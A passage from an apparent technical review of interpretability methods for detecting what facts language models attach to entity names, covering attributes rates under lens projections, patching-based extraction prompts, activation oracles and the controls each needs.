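| Kept | Liverpool, the Quarrymen, skiffle, harmonica, 1940, Julia | 6 |

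Most of the attributes linked to the song are facts about the recording. Its lyrics are in English, Lennon plays the piano on it, Apple released it, and the musicians recorded the strings in New York. Cynthia Powell, Lennon's first wife, is connected to the song only through him, so finding her name would be good evidence that the model had identified him. But she is also a correct answer to "the spouse of the performer", so her name might come from the second hop instead of from general enrichment.

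The formula removes the values in the first two rows, which leaves 13. The other removals are matters of judgement. Sean is Ono's son as well as Lennon's, so he could appear because the state already partly represents the answer. The Beatles had broken up before Lennon wrote "Imagine", so a database may not connect them with it, but almost any long text about the song mentions them. The song is also associated with Lennon's murder in December 1980, after which it reached number one in Britain, and with his son Julian, who sang it in public in 2022. Because a model learns from texts, associations like these can be as strong as facts in a database. It is reasonable to report results for both the 13 values and the 6 that remain after all the removals, since a finding that holds only for the larger set may come from the song.

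Even the six attributes are imperfect. Liverpool's airport bears Lennon's name and takes its motto from "Imagine". "Julia", his mother's name, is also a common first name and may share its first token with "Julian". The Quarrymen, the group he started before the Beatles, is the most specific of the six, but the name probably takes several tokens, so it suits extraction prompts better than a lens.

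The same subtraction can be done with bags of words, by running the Wikipedia recipe on both names and removing the song's tokens from Lennon's, but it works badly here. "Imagine" is an ordinary word, so the exact-name filter would also accept paragraphs about the band Imagine Dragons or Imagine Software, a 1980s games company based in Liverpool. A single paragraph that mentions Liverpool would remove that word from Lennon's set. Adding "song" or "John Lennon" to the search would find better paragraphs, but they would contain even more of Lennon's biography, which the subtraction would then delete from his set.

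Cutting the set from 24 values to 6 greatly reduces sensitivity. Even if all six were single tokens and ranked in the top 50, the attributes rate would be only 12%, so rates from sets of different sizes aren't comparable. A lack of hits is also weaker evidence than it would be with the full list, because the state may contain "singer", "rock" and "New York" because of Lennon, and the subtraction has discarded those values. Pooling hundreds of questions helps, but questions whose bridge entity has no discriminating attribute that the model knows must be excluded, which biases the sample towards famous people. "Liverpool" is also true of all four Beatles and many other musicians, so its hits should be compared with those from contrast prompts, whose descriptions refer to someone else.

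## The attributes rate and how it changes across layers

Once a researcher has an attribute set, computing the attributes rate takes only a few lines of code. Let $A_e$ be the set for entity $e$, and let $T_k(h^{\ell})$ be the $k$ tokens that rank highest in the lens projection of a hidden state. The rate is the share of those tokens that are in the set:

$$R_k(h^{\ell}, A_e) = \frac{|T_k(h^{\ell}) \cap A_e|}{k}$$

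Geva and colleagues use $k = 50$, so 24 matches give a rate of 48%. These steps produce a curve across the layers:

1. Collect prompts that contain the names of entities, and find the position of each name's last token.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the hidden state at that position after every layer.
3. Apply the model's final normalisation to each state and multiply the result by $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax is unnecessary because it doesn't change the ranking.
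4. Take the 50 tokens with the highest scores and count how many are in that entity's set.
5. Divide by 50, then average over the entities separately for each layer.

The top 50 tokens can include stopwords and fragments of one or two letters, which always count as misses because the sets exclude them. A list with 15 of them can't have a rate above 70%. A rate of 50% may therefore be closer to the maximum than it looks.

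### The 2023 curves

At the last token of the name, the average rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both GPT-2 and GPT-J. Geva and colleagues also measured the rate at the first token of the name, the token after the name, and the last token of the prompt, which are "Beats", "is" and "by" in "Beats Music is owned by". In the middle and upper layers, the rates at all three positions were much lower than at the last token of the name.

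The low rate at "is" is the most informative of these results. That token can attend to the whole name, so the model could have copied the related words there, but they seem to stay mostly at "Music". The low rates at the other two positions have simpler explanations. The state at "Beats" can't depend on "Music", which comes later, so it may not identify the company at all. At "by", the model is about to predict the owner's name, so the top tokens are presumably candidates for that one answer.

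### What counts as a high rate

Suppose the 50 tokens were a random draw from the vocabulary. Each would have a chance of $|A_e|/|V|$ of being in the set, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With GPT-2's average set of 1,154 tokens, the expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_k] = \frac{|A_e|}{|V|} = \frac{1{,}154}{50{,}257} \approx 2.3\%$$

This is about 1.15 matches in 50. Five or more matches would occur less than 1% of the time, so even a rate of 10% looks impressive by this standard.

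The standard is far too low, as the scores of unprocessed names show. Geva and colleagues applied the same score to the starting vectors of each name's tokens, before any layer had run. They tried both the average of those vectors and each vector separately:

| | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Average of the name's starting vectors | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Best single starting vector | 19.3% | 28.6% |
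| Last token of the name, highest layers | close to 50% | close to 50% |

The best single vector in GPT-2 scores more than eight times the random rate without any processing. This is probably partly because the sets include pieces of the name. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up starting vectors and to score its output, so a token's starting vector tends to give high scores to the token itself and its close variants. A name can also contain an informative word. The vector for "iPod" would presumably give "Apple" a high score even if the model had learned nothing about the iPod Classic.

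The natural baseline for a curve measured at "nea" is the starting vector of "nea". Neither figure for the starting vectors quite matches this. The figure for the best single vector is inflated because that vector is chosen as the best of several, and averaging the vectors for "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" may blur what each one encodes. Still, the figures show roughly how much the layers add. The gain over the best single vector is about 30 percentage points in GPT-2 and 20 in GPT-J, which is substantial but much less than the comparison with random tokens suggests.

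The random rate also matters when comparing models. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, measured the attributes rate in LLaMA-7B and in ten versions of it that had further training on following instructions. The rate peaked at about 30% and fell after layer 25 of 32. They attribute the lower peak to differences in the Wikipedia text and the prompts, but they couldn't check this because the 2023 sets were unpublished. (They also read the 2023 peak as 40%, not 50%.)

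Their sets should, if anything, have produced a higher rate, because they were built from up to 500 snippets per subject instead of 100 paragraphs and averaged 1,936 tokens. LLaMA's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, so random tokens would score about 6%. That puts the peak about 24 points above chance, compared with nearly 50 in GPT-2. The gap is probably smaller because the score depends heavily on the tokeniser, the texts and the lens, not because LLaMA-7B knows less than GPT-2, which is a much weaker model. If so, the score's absolute value means little outside one experiment.

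### Scoring a state against the wrong entity

A better baseline keeps the state and changes the set. If the state at "Messier" matches 45% of the time with Mark Messier's set and 40% with Sukarno's, then most of the matches are words that would fit anyone. For $n$ entities, the calculation is a table of every state scored against every set:

$$M_{ij} = R_k(h_i, A_j), \qquad S_i = M_{ii} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}$$

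The diagonal entries are the ordinary attributes rates. $S_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry minus the same state's average rate with other entities' sets. Larger sets match more often, and set sizes vary (the standard deviation in Fierro and colleagues' data is 1,036 tokens), so it helps to sample the same number of tokens from each set before computing the rates.

Linear probes have a similar safeguard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes control tasks, in which a researcher trains a second probe on random labels. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second probe's. A plain lens isn't trained, so it needs no second decoder, and swapping the sets is enough.

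The choice of other entities determines what the baseline removes. GPT-J's top tokens for Messier at layer 22 include "NHL", "hockey" and "ice", but also "National", "Award" and "career". The last three are general words that also appear in its list for Joe Montana, an American football player. A baseline that scores Messier's state against Montana's set would remove the credit for these general words and keep the credit for the hockey words.

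Scoring Messier's hidden state against the attribute set of another hockey player, such as Wayne Gretzky, would be a much harder test. Gretzky also played for the Oilers and the Rangers, so the comparison would cancel several true facts about Messier as well as the general vocabulary of hockey. A difference near zero would therefore be weak evidence that the state lacks facts about him. Comparisons with random entities and with similar ones are both worth reporting.

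The objects rate of Choe and colleagues needs such a baseline even more, because it also counts near-synonyms of the words in a set. The random rate can therefore no longer be calculated from the size of the set.

### Related words and true facts

The lists that Geva and colleagues print let us check how informative a match is. Here are their tokens for Messier at layer 35 of GPT-2, with stopwords and word fragments already removed. The middle column assumes that the Wikipedia paragraphs about him mention all these teams and cities.

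| Tokens | Probable matches | Separate facts about Messier |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey, hockey | 2 | 1 |
| NHL | 1 | 1 |
| Rangers, Canucks, Oilers | 3 | 3 |
| Islanders, Leafs, Montreal | 3 | 0 |
| Jr, Sr | 0 (too short) | 0 |
| **Total of 11 tokens** | **9** | **5** |

The attributes rate for this list would be 82%, though fewer than half of the tokens stand for separate facts about him. The other four matching tokens are the second "hockey" and three words for opponents.

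Other lists have the same problem. For the iPod Classic, GPT-2's top tokens at layer 35 include "Bluetooth", "iOS" and "Android", none of which the device had. They also include "iPod", which only repeats the name. "Bangkok" would count as a match for Sukarno only if one of the paragraphs about him happened to mention the city, perhaps in connection with a state visit.

Duplicates are easier to fix than unrelated facts. GPT-J's list for Messier at layer 17 contains both "hockey" and "Hockey". It also contains "ice" twice, presumably as two different tokens, one with a space in front and one without. Removing spaces and converting to lowercase in both the list and the set before counting would merge these forms, but it would occasionally create false matches, such as "Apple" the company with "apple" the fruit.

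Fierro and colleagues' results are further evidence that the rate doesn't track correct knowledge. All ten instruction-tuned models had higher attributes rates than the original LLaMA-7B, but three of them answered slightly fewer factual prompts correctly. The lowest scored 69.6%, compared with 71.8% for the original. Differences in the prompts may also explain part of the rise in the rate. The tuned models were instructed to finish a sentence concisely, while the original model was given openings such as "It is widely known that".

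The attributes rate measures how much of a state's readable content is related to an entity. It is useful for tracking how the state at "Messier" changes from layer to layer, but it can't show that the model has learned which teams Messier played for.

### Why the answer is often missing

A low rate can also be misleading, because a state may carry a fact that ranks well below the top 50. For example, the answers that GPT-2's attention extracted ranked about 1,000th on average in the projection of the subject's state.

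This average suggests that the answer usually ranked outside the top 50, but it doesn't prove it. The average would be about the same if the answer ranked 10th in 95% of cases and 20,000th in the other 5%. The median would show whether the answer was usually outside the top 50, but Geva and colleagues report only the average. Either way, their point that attention doesn't simply copy the subject's top word to the end of the prompt holds.

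A rank of 1,000 is also in the top 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary, whereas a random token would rank about 25,000th on average. The state may therefore rank the correct answer well above most words even when the attributes rate doesn't count it. One remedy is to use the whole ranking, for example by measuring how often an attribute from the set ranks above a random token from outside it. A score of 50% would then mean no information, and every attribute would contribute.

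Such a score needs the same comparison with other entities, because common words rank high for almost any state. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described beginner, shows this on GPT-2 small. The lens adds a fixed amount to each token's score regardless of the input, and this amount correlates at 0.66 with the log of the token's frequency. When the author subtracted it, the typical rank of the model's own next word in the first layer's projection fell from 43rd to 910th, so much of the lens's apparent success in early layers had come from ranking common words high.

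The top 50 tokens also don't show which information the model goes on to use. Barez and colleagues argue that, for lenses in general, the tokens are at most information that someone can recover from the state. At Messier's name, "Islanders" may rank near the top without affecting any answer, and "Oilers" could affect the answer even at a rank of 1,000.

### Is the rising curve a product of the lens?

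Lens projection is less reliable in early layers, so the attributes rate could rise across layers only because the hidden states become easier to decode, even if they encoded all the facts from the start.

The problem is much worse in some models than in others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the plain lens works reasonably well for GPT-2. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it showed nothing interpretable before layer 21. It also strongly favoured certain words regardless of the text. Averaged over many texts, its predictions differed from the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the input token. At the end of a name, this would count as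 a match, since the sets include pieces of the name.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that poor early projections could explain their curve. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate is low at the starting vectors and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate.

The first argument is fairly strong for GPT-2. Its starting vectors come from the same matrix that scores the output, so the lens should be able to read them, and a low rate there probably means that few facts are present. The argument is weaker for GPT-J, which uses two separate matrices. The argument from the last few layers is less convincing, because those layers also prepare the next word, which may well be related to the entity. Neither argument is much help with the middle of the curve, so the facts could have arrived well before the lens showed them.

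Some of their other data suggest that this happens. For Brett Hull, another hockey player, one component of the MLP update at layer 4 promotes "Hockey", "NHL" and "League". Yet the list for Messier contains no hockey words at layer 25. These are two different players, and one component is a small part of an update, but it seems likely that GPT-2 adds information about hockey to the hidden states of such names long before the lens can detect it.

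The better reply to this objection is the experiment in which cancelling early MLP updates cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%. It compares two states from the same layer, so the lens should be about equally reliable for both. Early layers evidently contribute a lot to what the lens shows later, even if little of that contribution is visible in the early layers themselves. So the rise in the curve is probably real, but it lags behind the enrichment, and the layer where it becomes steep is a poor estimate of where the model retrieves the facts.

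### What trained lenses change

The usual remedy for poor early projections is a lens with some trained parameters. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens gives each layer a matrix $C_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, which translate the state into the form that the output step expects:

$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(C_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell)\big)$$

They train both so the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the lens much better at predicting the model's output from early layers and removes most of the preference for particular words.

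A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which is the wrong target for the attributes rate. The next word after a name is often "is" or "was", and each such word in the top 50 counts as a miss. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four models, including the largest GPT-2. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third in the model's final output. An attributes-rate curve based on this lens would start low and rise as rarer words replaced the common ones, whether or not the early states contained facts.

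Gupta and colleagues interpret the common words as the model's early guesses, and they tested the lens to confirm that it reflects what early states contain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests a less interesting explanation. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's whole advantage over the plain lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. A fixed vector trained to predict the next word would favour the most common words. The models are different, so both findings may be right. In either case, the comparison with other entities' sets would expose the problem, because a list that barely depends on the name will match the wrong sets about as often as the right one.

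The tuned lens also tends to show the answer early. On a question with the unstated middle step "Mars" and the answer "red", it showed "red" from 38% of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers. The Jacobian lens showed "color" first, then "Mars" and then "red". The plain lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it produced only fragments until 58% of the way through.

The Jacobian lens probably suits the attributes rate better because it estimates a state's effect on everything the model might write later, not only on the next word. In six tests with known intermediate concepts, it recovered more of them than either of the other lenses did, though its lead over the plain lens was modest on multi-step questions. At the beginning of the curve, its output is as hard to interpret as that of the other two.

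A variant, the template lens, can score words that take several tokens. To build the direction for a word, the researchers averaged the model's states at the ends of passages written so that the word would come next, then adjusted the average to emphasize what distinguishes that word from others. A set could then include "Quarrymen" as one entry, though each word requires a few hundred model runs. The template lens, too, sometimes shows the answer early.

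Newer lenses may not help with GPT-2. In the forum post on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next word lower than the plain lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. That comparison is rather unfair, because the Jacobian lens isn't meant to predict the next word, and it was also the worst of the three lenses at this in Claude. But it also did worse than the plain lens on words up to five positions ahead, which is closer to what it should be good at. The author fitted it on at most 150 texts instead of 1,000, though in Claude as few as 10 were enough for it to beat the other lenses. The plain lens may therefore have been a reasonable choice for the 2023 curves in GPT-2.

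## Attribute-extraction prompts and what a correct answer shows

A lens lists only what ranks highest in a hidden state, which may not include the fact a researcher cares about. With an attribute-extraction prompt, the researcher can ask for that fact directly.

### Requesting one attribute

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this on GPT-J. To find out whether the state at the end of "United States" yields the country's largest city, they did the following:

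1. Run the model on a short text that mentions the United States (up to 20 tokens from a Wikipedia article).
2. Copy the hidden state at "States" after some layer, called the source layer.
3. Run the model on "The largest city in x" and, at some target layer, replace the state at "x" with the copy.
4. Let the model write up to 20 tokens, and count a success if "New York City" appears anywhere in them.

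The experiment covered all 784 combinations of source and target layer in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, with five source texts per fact. The facts came from lists that Hernandez and colleagues compiled, excluding any that GPT-J couldn't complete when it processed the name normally. That left 12 tasks and 1,453 examples.

For comparison, they trained a logistic regression probe on each layer's states. Patching was significantly more accurate on six tasks and significantly less accurate on one (naming the category an object belongs to). On the other five there was no clear difference. These are the results for the seven factual tasks, averaged over source layers:

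| Task | Probe | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| CEO of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Company that makes a product | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage. Six of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 examples, and a probe can only give answers that occur in its training data. Most companies have a different CEO, so the right name for a new company was usually not among the probe's options. On seven further tasks, including capitals and largest cities, the probe scored zero, presumably for the same reason. On tasks where the same few answers recur, such as sports and positions, it did about as well as patching. The test is good evidence that patching can recover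 many kinds of attribute without training, but much weaker evidence about which method is better at detecting what a state holds.

Patching worked best from early and middle source layers, and nearly all the cases where it did worse than the probe were in late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think this is because late states shift towards predicting the next token. The attribute may still be in the late state, but in a form that the second run can't easily use.

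### Extraction accuracy and the choice of layer

To measure enrichment with such prompts, a researcher needs one for each fact on the entity's list. Let $F_e$ be the tested facts about entity $e$, each with a relation $r$ and a value $v$. Let $G_m(h, r)$ be the text that the model writes when the state $h$ replaces "x" at target layer $m$ in the prompt for $r$. The extraction accuracy is the share of facts that come out:

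$$X_m(h) = \frac{|\{(r, v) \in F_e : v \text{ appears in } G_m(h, r)\}|}{|F_e|}$$

With the six discriminating attributes of John Lennon, a state that yields Liverpool, the harmonica and 1940 scores 50%.

This definition fixes the target layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead counted an answer as correct if it appeared for any target layer, which gives the model 28 chances per question. If a wrong state produces the right word with probability $q$ at each layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of at least one hit in $M$ layers is

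$$1 - (1 - q)^M$$

For $q = 2\%$ and $M = 28$, this is 43%. A state with no information about Lennon would then produce correct answers for between two and three of his six attributes on average. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar answers, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still be large.

An experiment with invented people suggests how often repeated guessing can produce a correct answer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on biographies of people whose tastes they had assigned at random. They then patched the fine-tuned model's states for these people into a copy that had never been trained on the biographies. Patching gave the right favourite board game for 27% of the people and the right sport for 24%, counting a correct answer at any of 32 target layers. Without patching,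 they then asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times with different random seeds. It scored 19% on both, compared with 0% for board games and 3% for sports on a single attempt. The number of popular sports is limited, so 32 guesses cover a good part of them.

Researchers should therefore choose the target layer using a separate set of entities, or report results for every layer. The scores can also be unstable. When Li and colleagues reran one of their patching tests with the jobs in a different order on the hardware, the average rose from 38% to 49%.

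Text matching also introduces errors. In another model, one of the few hits from patching was an answer that happened to form part of a longer word. For Lennon, a search for "1940" would accept "the 1940s".

### Prompts for a description

The prompt can also ask for an open description. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B described Wales at first and Diana by layer 6. For "Will Smith", the same model described the Smithsonian museum, then a rock band, then the actor. Pythia 12B first described the gun maker Smith & Wesson.

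Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated this for the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular entities in a question-answering dataset, using the first ten layers of Vicuna. They scored each description by its overlap with the entity's description on Wikipedia. The overlap grew over the first five layers and then slowly fell. It was much lower for the rare entities, as one would expect if the model enriches names it knows well. But a model that knows little about an entity will also describe it poorly when given the name as text, so the gap doesn't show that the hidden states of rare names identify their entities less completely.

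The fall after layer 5 is probably at least partly an artefact. With "Paris Hilton", Vicuna described the hotel chain and then the socialite, but from layer 7 onwards it wrote things like "Placeholder for a variable or concept". The patch replaces the state at "x" only from the target layer up, so every token the model generates can still attend to the original "x" in the layers below.

Models trained to describe hidden states are more fluent, but they make things up. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that describes a hidden state in words and one that reconstructs the state from the description. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. In all four, more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions either contradicted the source text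 or had no support in it. For example, one text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The figure overstates the problem for research on enrichment, because a true fact that the model recalled but the text didn't mention would also count as unsupported. Even so, a researcher can't assume that every claim in an open description reflects information in the hidden state.

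### Reachable and stored facts

If Lennon's state in "The birthplace of x" produces "Liverpool", the state may have contained his birthplace, or later layers may have looked it up. Spelled out, the reasoning for the first conclusion is:

1. With Lennon's state in place of "x", the model writes "Liverpool".
2. With no patch, or with another singer's state, it doesn't.
3. So something in Lennon's state makes the difference.
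4. The layers after the patch only read the state and add no facts of their own.
5. So the state already contained the birthplace.

Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 is the problem, because after a patch at an early layer, the remaining layers still include the MLPs that enrich names in ordinary text.

Without step 4, the argument supports a weaker claim, which is that the birthplace is reachable from the state with the help of the remaining layers. This is still worth knowing, because the state must then distinguish Lennon from most people born elsewhere. (It needn't single him out, since "one of the Beatles" is enough to get to Liverpool.)

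The difference is easiest to see with a vector that no layer has processed. Patching the starting vector for "France" in place of x in "The capital of x" before the first layer is the same as typing "The capital of France", and the model will answer "Paris".

This is a problem for detecting enrichment with patching, which requires a decoder to recover more from a later state than from the starting vector. With a very early target layer, the starting vector of "France" already yields everything the model can generate about the country, so no later state can do better. Longer names do show a rise, because the starting vector of "Wales" doesn't identify Diana and the state at layer 6 does. But that rise may only reflect the model combining the tokens of the name. Diana's dates and her marriage appeared in the same layer as her name, with more than 30 of Vicuna's layers still to run after the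 patch. Either the state had acquired all of those facts by layer 6, or the model retrieved them after the patch, once the state identified her. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

GPT-J's results by target layer are also consistent with a lookup. Success was highest when the source and target layers were both early or in the middle, and it fell when the patch came late and left few layers to run. But the leftover "x" could explain that fall too, so the pattern doesn't establish that a lookup occurred.

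### Linear readers

One way to keep the reader from looking things up is to give it no layers at all. Hernandez and colleagues replaced everything between the subject's state and the answer with one linear map per relation:

$$\text{LRE}(h) = \beta W_r h + b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ estimates how a small change in the subject's state affects the model's final state, averaged over eight examples such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". The vector $b_r$ is a constant for the relation, and $\beta$ scales up the estimated changes, which come out too small. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix gives a ranked list of instruments instead of likely next words. Applying this procedure at every layer gives an "attribute lens" for one relation.

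For 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. It did much worse on the subjects' starting vectors, so the early layers must add something the map uses. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* reports the same pattern for its probes, which found some signal in the starting vectors but considerably more in the middle and late layers. For long names, part of that gain could again come from assembling the name.

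A correct answer from a linear map is better evidence for a stored fact than a correct answer after an early patch, because a linear map can't carry out a lookup that takes several steps. It still isn't proof. $W_r$ comes from the model's own later layers, where some attention heads link a name directly to an attribute, as with "iPod" and "Apple", and the map can include such links. When the map fails, as it does on CEOs, the fact may still be present in a non-linear form. Patching got 47.8% of the CEOs right, which either a non-linear form or a multi-step lookup would explain.

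### Answers that come from the relation

If the wording of the prompt already favours the correct answer, the model may give that answer even when the patched state contributes little. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (*Summing Up The Facts*, 2023) studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of". They measured how much each attention head adds to the score of each possible answer, and divided that amount among the tokens the head attended to.

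Some heads attend to Bryant's name and promote his attributes. Others attend to "plays the sport of" and promote sports in general, including tennis, golf and football. These relation heads promote some sports more than others, but which ones hardly depends on the athlete. MLPs at the last token act similarly and don't single out the correct sport either. The correct sport scores highest because both the subject and the relation contribute to it. The dataset was small and handwritten, and in larger models the relation heads seem to depend more on the subject.

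An extraction prompt keeps the relation but replaces the subject with a placeholder, so "The instrument played by x" will raise the score of "guitar" whatever state is patched into "x". If the patched state contributes little, the answer will be of the right kind but not specific to the subject. For example, Li and colleagues patched a state from a text about a New Zealand coin into several prompts about currency, and the model wrote about the UAE dirham and pesos.

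A model's learned associations can also override the information in the patched state. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, ran four models on sentences like "Here is a purple broccoli" and patched the state at "broccoli" into "The color of x is green or purple?" The models often answered "green". Across all four, the answer matched the source text 18.84% less often for objects with a strong usual colour than for objects without one. They attribute this to bias in the run that answers the question. The state itself may also contribute, because a model that enriches "broccoli" with its typical attributes would add "green" to a state that also carries "purple".

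Their remedy is to subtract the scores that the model gives without the patch:

$$p(y) = \text{softmax}\big((1 + \alpha)\, l_{\text{patched}}(y) - \alpha\, l_{\text{unpatched}}(y)\big)$$

Here $l$ is the score of each possible next token and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, which improved results by up to 33% in relative terms. However, this correction would be wrong for a study of enrichment. The unpatched prompt contains the word "broccoli", so the subtraction removes general information about broccoli. If the prompt contained "John Lennon" instead, the subtraction would remove attributes such as Liverpool, which the study would be trying to detect.

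### Answering from the text alone

The main purpose of the study by Li and colleagues was to find out whether readers of hidden states reveal anything that the input text doesn't. They call such information privileged. They compared three ways of answering questions from six of the GPT-J tasks:

- patching a single state, with a hit at any target layer counting as correct;
- a reader that they had fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states, and which receives the states of every token in the text;
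- the same base model with no hidden states, which simply reads the source text and the question.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model averaged 64%, the trained reader 64% and patching 38%. On Ministral 8B, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%.

The states may still have held facts despite this result. When a model reads "United States" as text, it enriches those tokens too, so the text-only run may use the same kind of state that the other two methods receive. But correct answers to these questions don't show whether the states held facts or only the name, because a reader that recovers only the name could do equally well.

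Li and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the source text from its hidden states. The reconstruction was nearly perfect when the models had the states of all tokens, but with only one state it kept the general structure and often lost key words. They then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This approach did about as well as the trained reader on most tasks when it used all the states, and it matched patching on about half of the tasks when it used one. When they limited patching to one target layer, reconstruction always did better.

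To separate the reader's knowledge from the target's, they turned to the invented people. There were three versions of the dataset. In the original, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the same people have each other's attributes. In the fantasy version, both names and values are made up, such as a sport called Zephyrball. Only the target model learned the facts, and its input was just "My name is" followed by the name. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama:

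| Version | Method | Country | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Text only | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| | Patching | 17% | 40% | 42% |
| | Trained reader | 72% | 29% | 42% |
| Shuffled | Text only | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| | Patching | 9% | 24% | 27% |
| | Trained reader | 3% | 8% | 1% |
| Fantasy | All three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained reader's accuracy on countries fell from 72% to 3% with the shuffle. When Li and colleagues scored its answers on the same kind of states against the original, unshuffled attributes, it got 94% of the countries "right", so its answers hadn't become random. The target model had learned that Aziz comes from somewhere else, but the reader still answered Pakistan, based on his name. This is the study's best evidence that a reader can identify someone from the states and supply the facts itself. The reader had the states of every token, which makes a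 name easy to recover. With patching, which uses a single state, the difference for countries was much smaller (14% against 9%).

The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret, because a reader that was never trained on the word "Zephyrball" might fail to write it even if the hidden state encoded it. The target model had learned the facts, since it gave the right country 86% of the time when asked directly.

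In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the fantasy names to an ordinary Llama (the target), which had not been trained on those people, and patched its states into a copy that had (the reader). Patching gave the right answer 24–50% of the time, depending on the attribute. This is weaker evidence of lookup than it first appears, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and patching again had 32 chances to produce the right one. Patching did almost as well in the reverse case, where the target had been trained on the people and the reader only on other people from the same world (35% on average, compared with 37%). Much of both scores could therefore be guesses from a short list of values that the reader had learned.

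### Readers that don't know the facts

If the reader never learned a fact, it can't recall that fact from its own training, so accuracy above chance has to come from the state. Using a different model as the reader hasn't worked well so far. When Li and colleagues had Ministral read Llama's states, the trained reader's accuracy fell from 79% to 0% on currencies, and it did almost as badly on the rest.

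In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a single model and responded to an earlier version of the study. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states. They trained their oracle on about a million varied examples, all with hidden states from the original model. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of that model on biographies of 100 invented people with shuffled attributes, and gave the oracle that copy's hidden states for "My name is" followed by a name.

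For three open models, patching without any training got about 5% of the attributes right, and the fully trained oracle got about 14%. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%, though the amount of training made no measurable difference for that model. The oracle had never seen the biographies, so these results suggest that the target model's layers had stored some facts in the states at a name before anyone asked about them.

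The gain from 5% to 14% may partly reflect better guessing, because a trained oracle answers briefly and in the right format. Scoring its answers against the wrong person's attributes would show how much of the 14% is luck. But 14% may also understate what the states contain, because the oracle was not trained on fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models' knowledge also depended on how the question was asked. They answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

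*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists recovery of the input text as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts, and treats whether a concept can be decoded from the state and whether the oracle names it as separate questions. An oracle's failure to mention Liverpool would therefore be weak evidence that the state lacks it.

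### Controls for an extraction test

The easiest control is to run each extraction prompt with "x" unchanged. The researcher can remove any value that the model still writes, because it isn't evidence of what the hidden state contains. This catches only some of the defaults, because a model may treat a bare "x" as a variable in algebra rather than a person. For questions about Lennon, a hidden state from the end of "a singer" is a better neutral filler.

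Another entity's state makes a stronger comparison, for the same reason that scoring against the wrong entity helps with the attributes rate. Instead of searching the generated text, a researcher can measure how much more probable "Liverpool" becomes with Lennon's state than with the states of $n$ other singers:

$$\Delta(v) = \log p(v \mid r, h_{\text{Lennon}}) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(v \mid r, h_j)$$

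The relation's own contribution appears in both terms, so it largely cancels. Lek and colleagues use a similar difference to test explanations. They compare the probability of the right answer given the matching explanation with its probability given the explanation of a near-identical text with a different answer. By this measure, the explanations became more informative early in training, even as the share of unsupported claims grew.

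Without this comparison, a high score can be misleading. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a set of altered models, each with its own target word. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where the target was a different word, so the high score for "book" meant very little.

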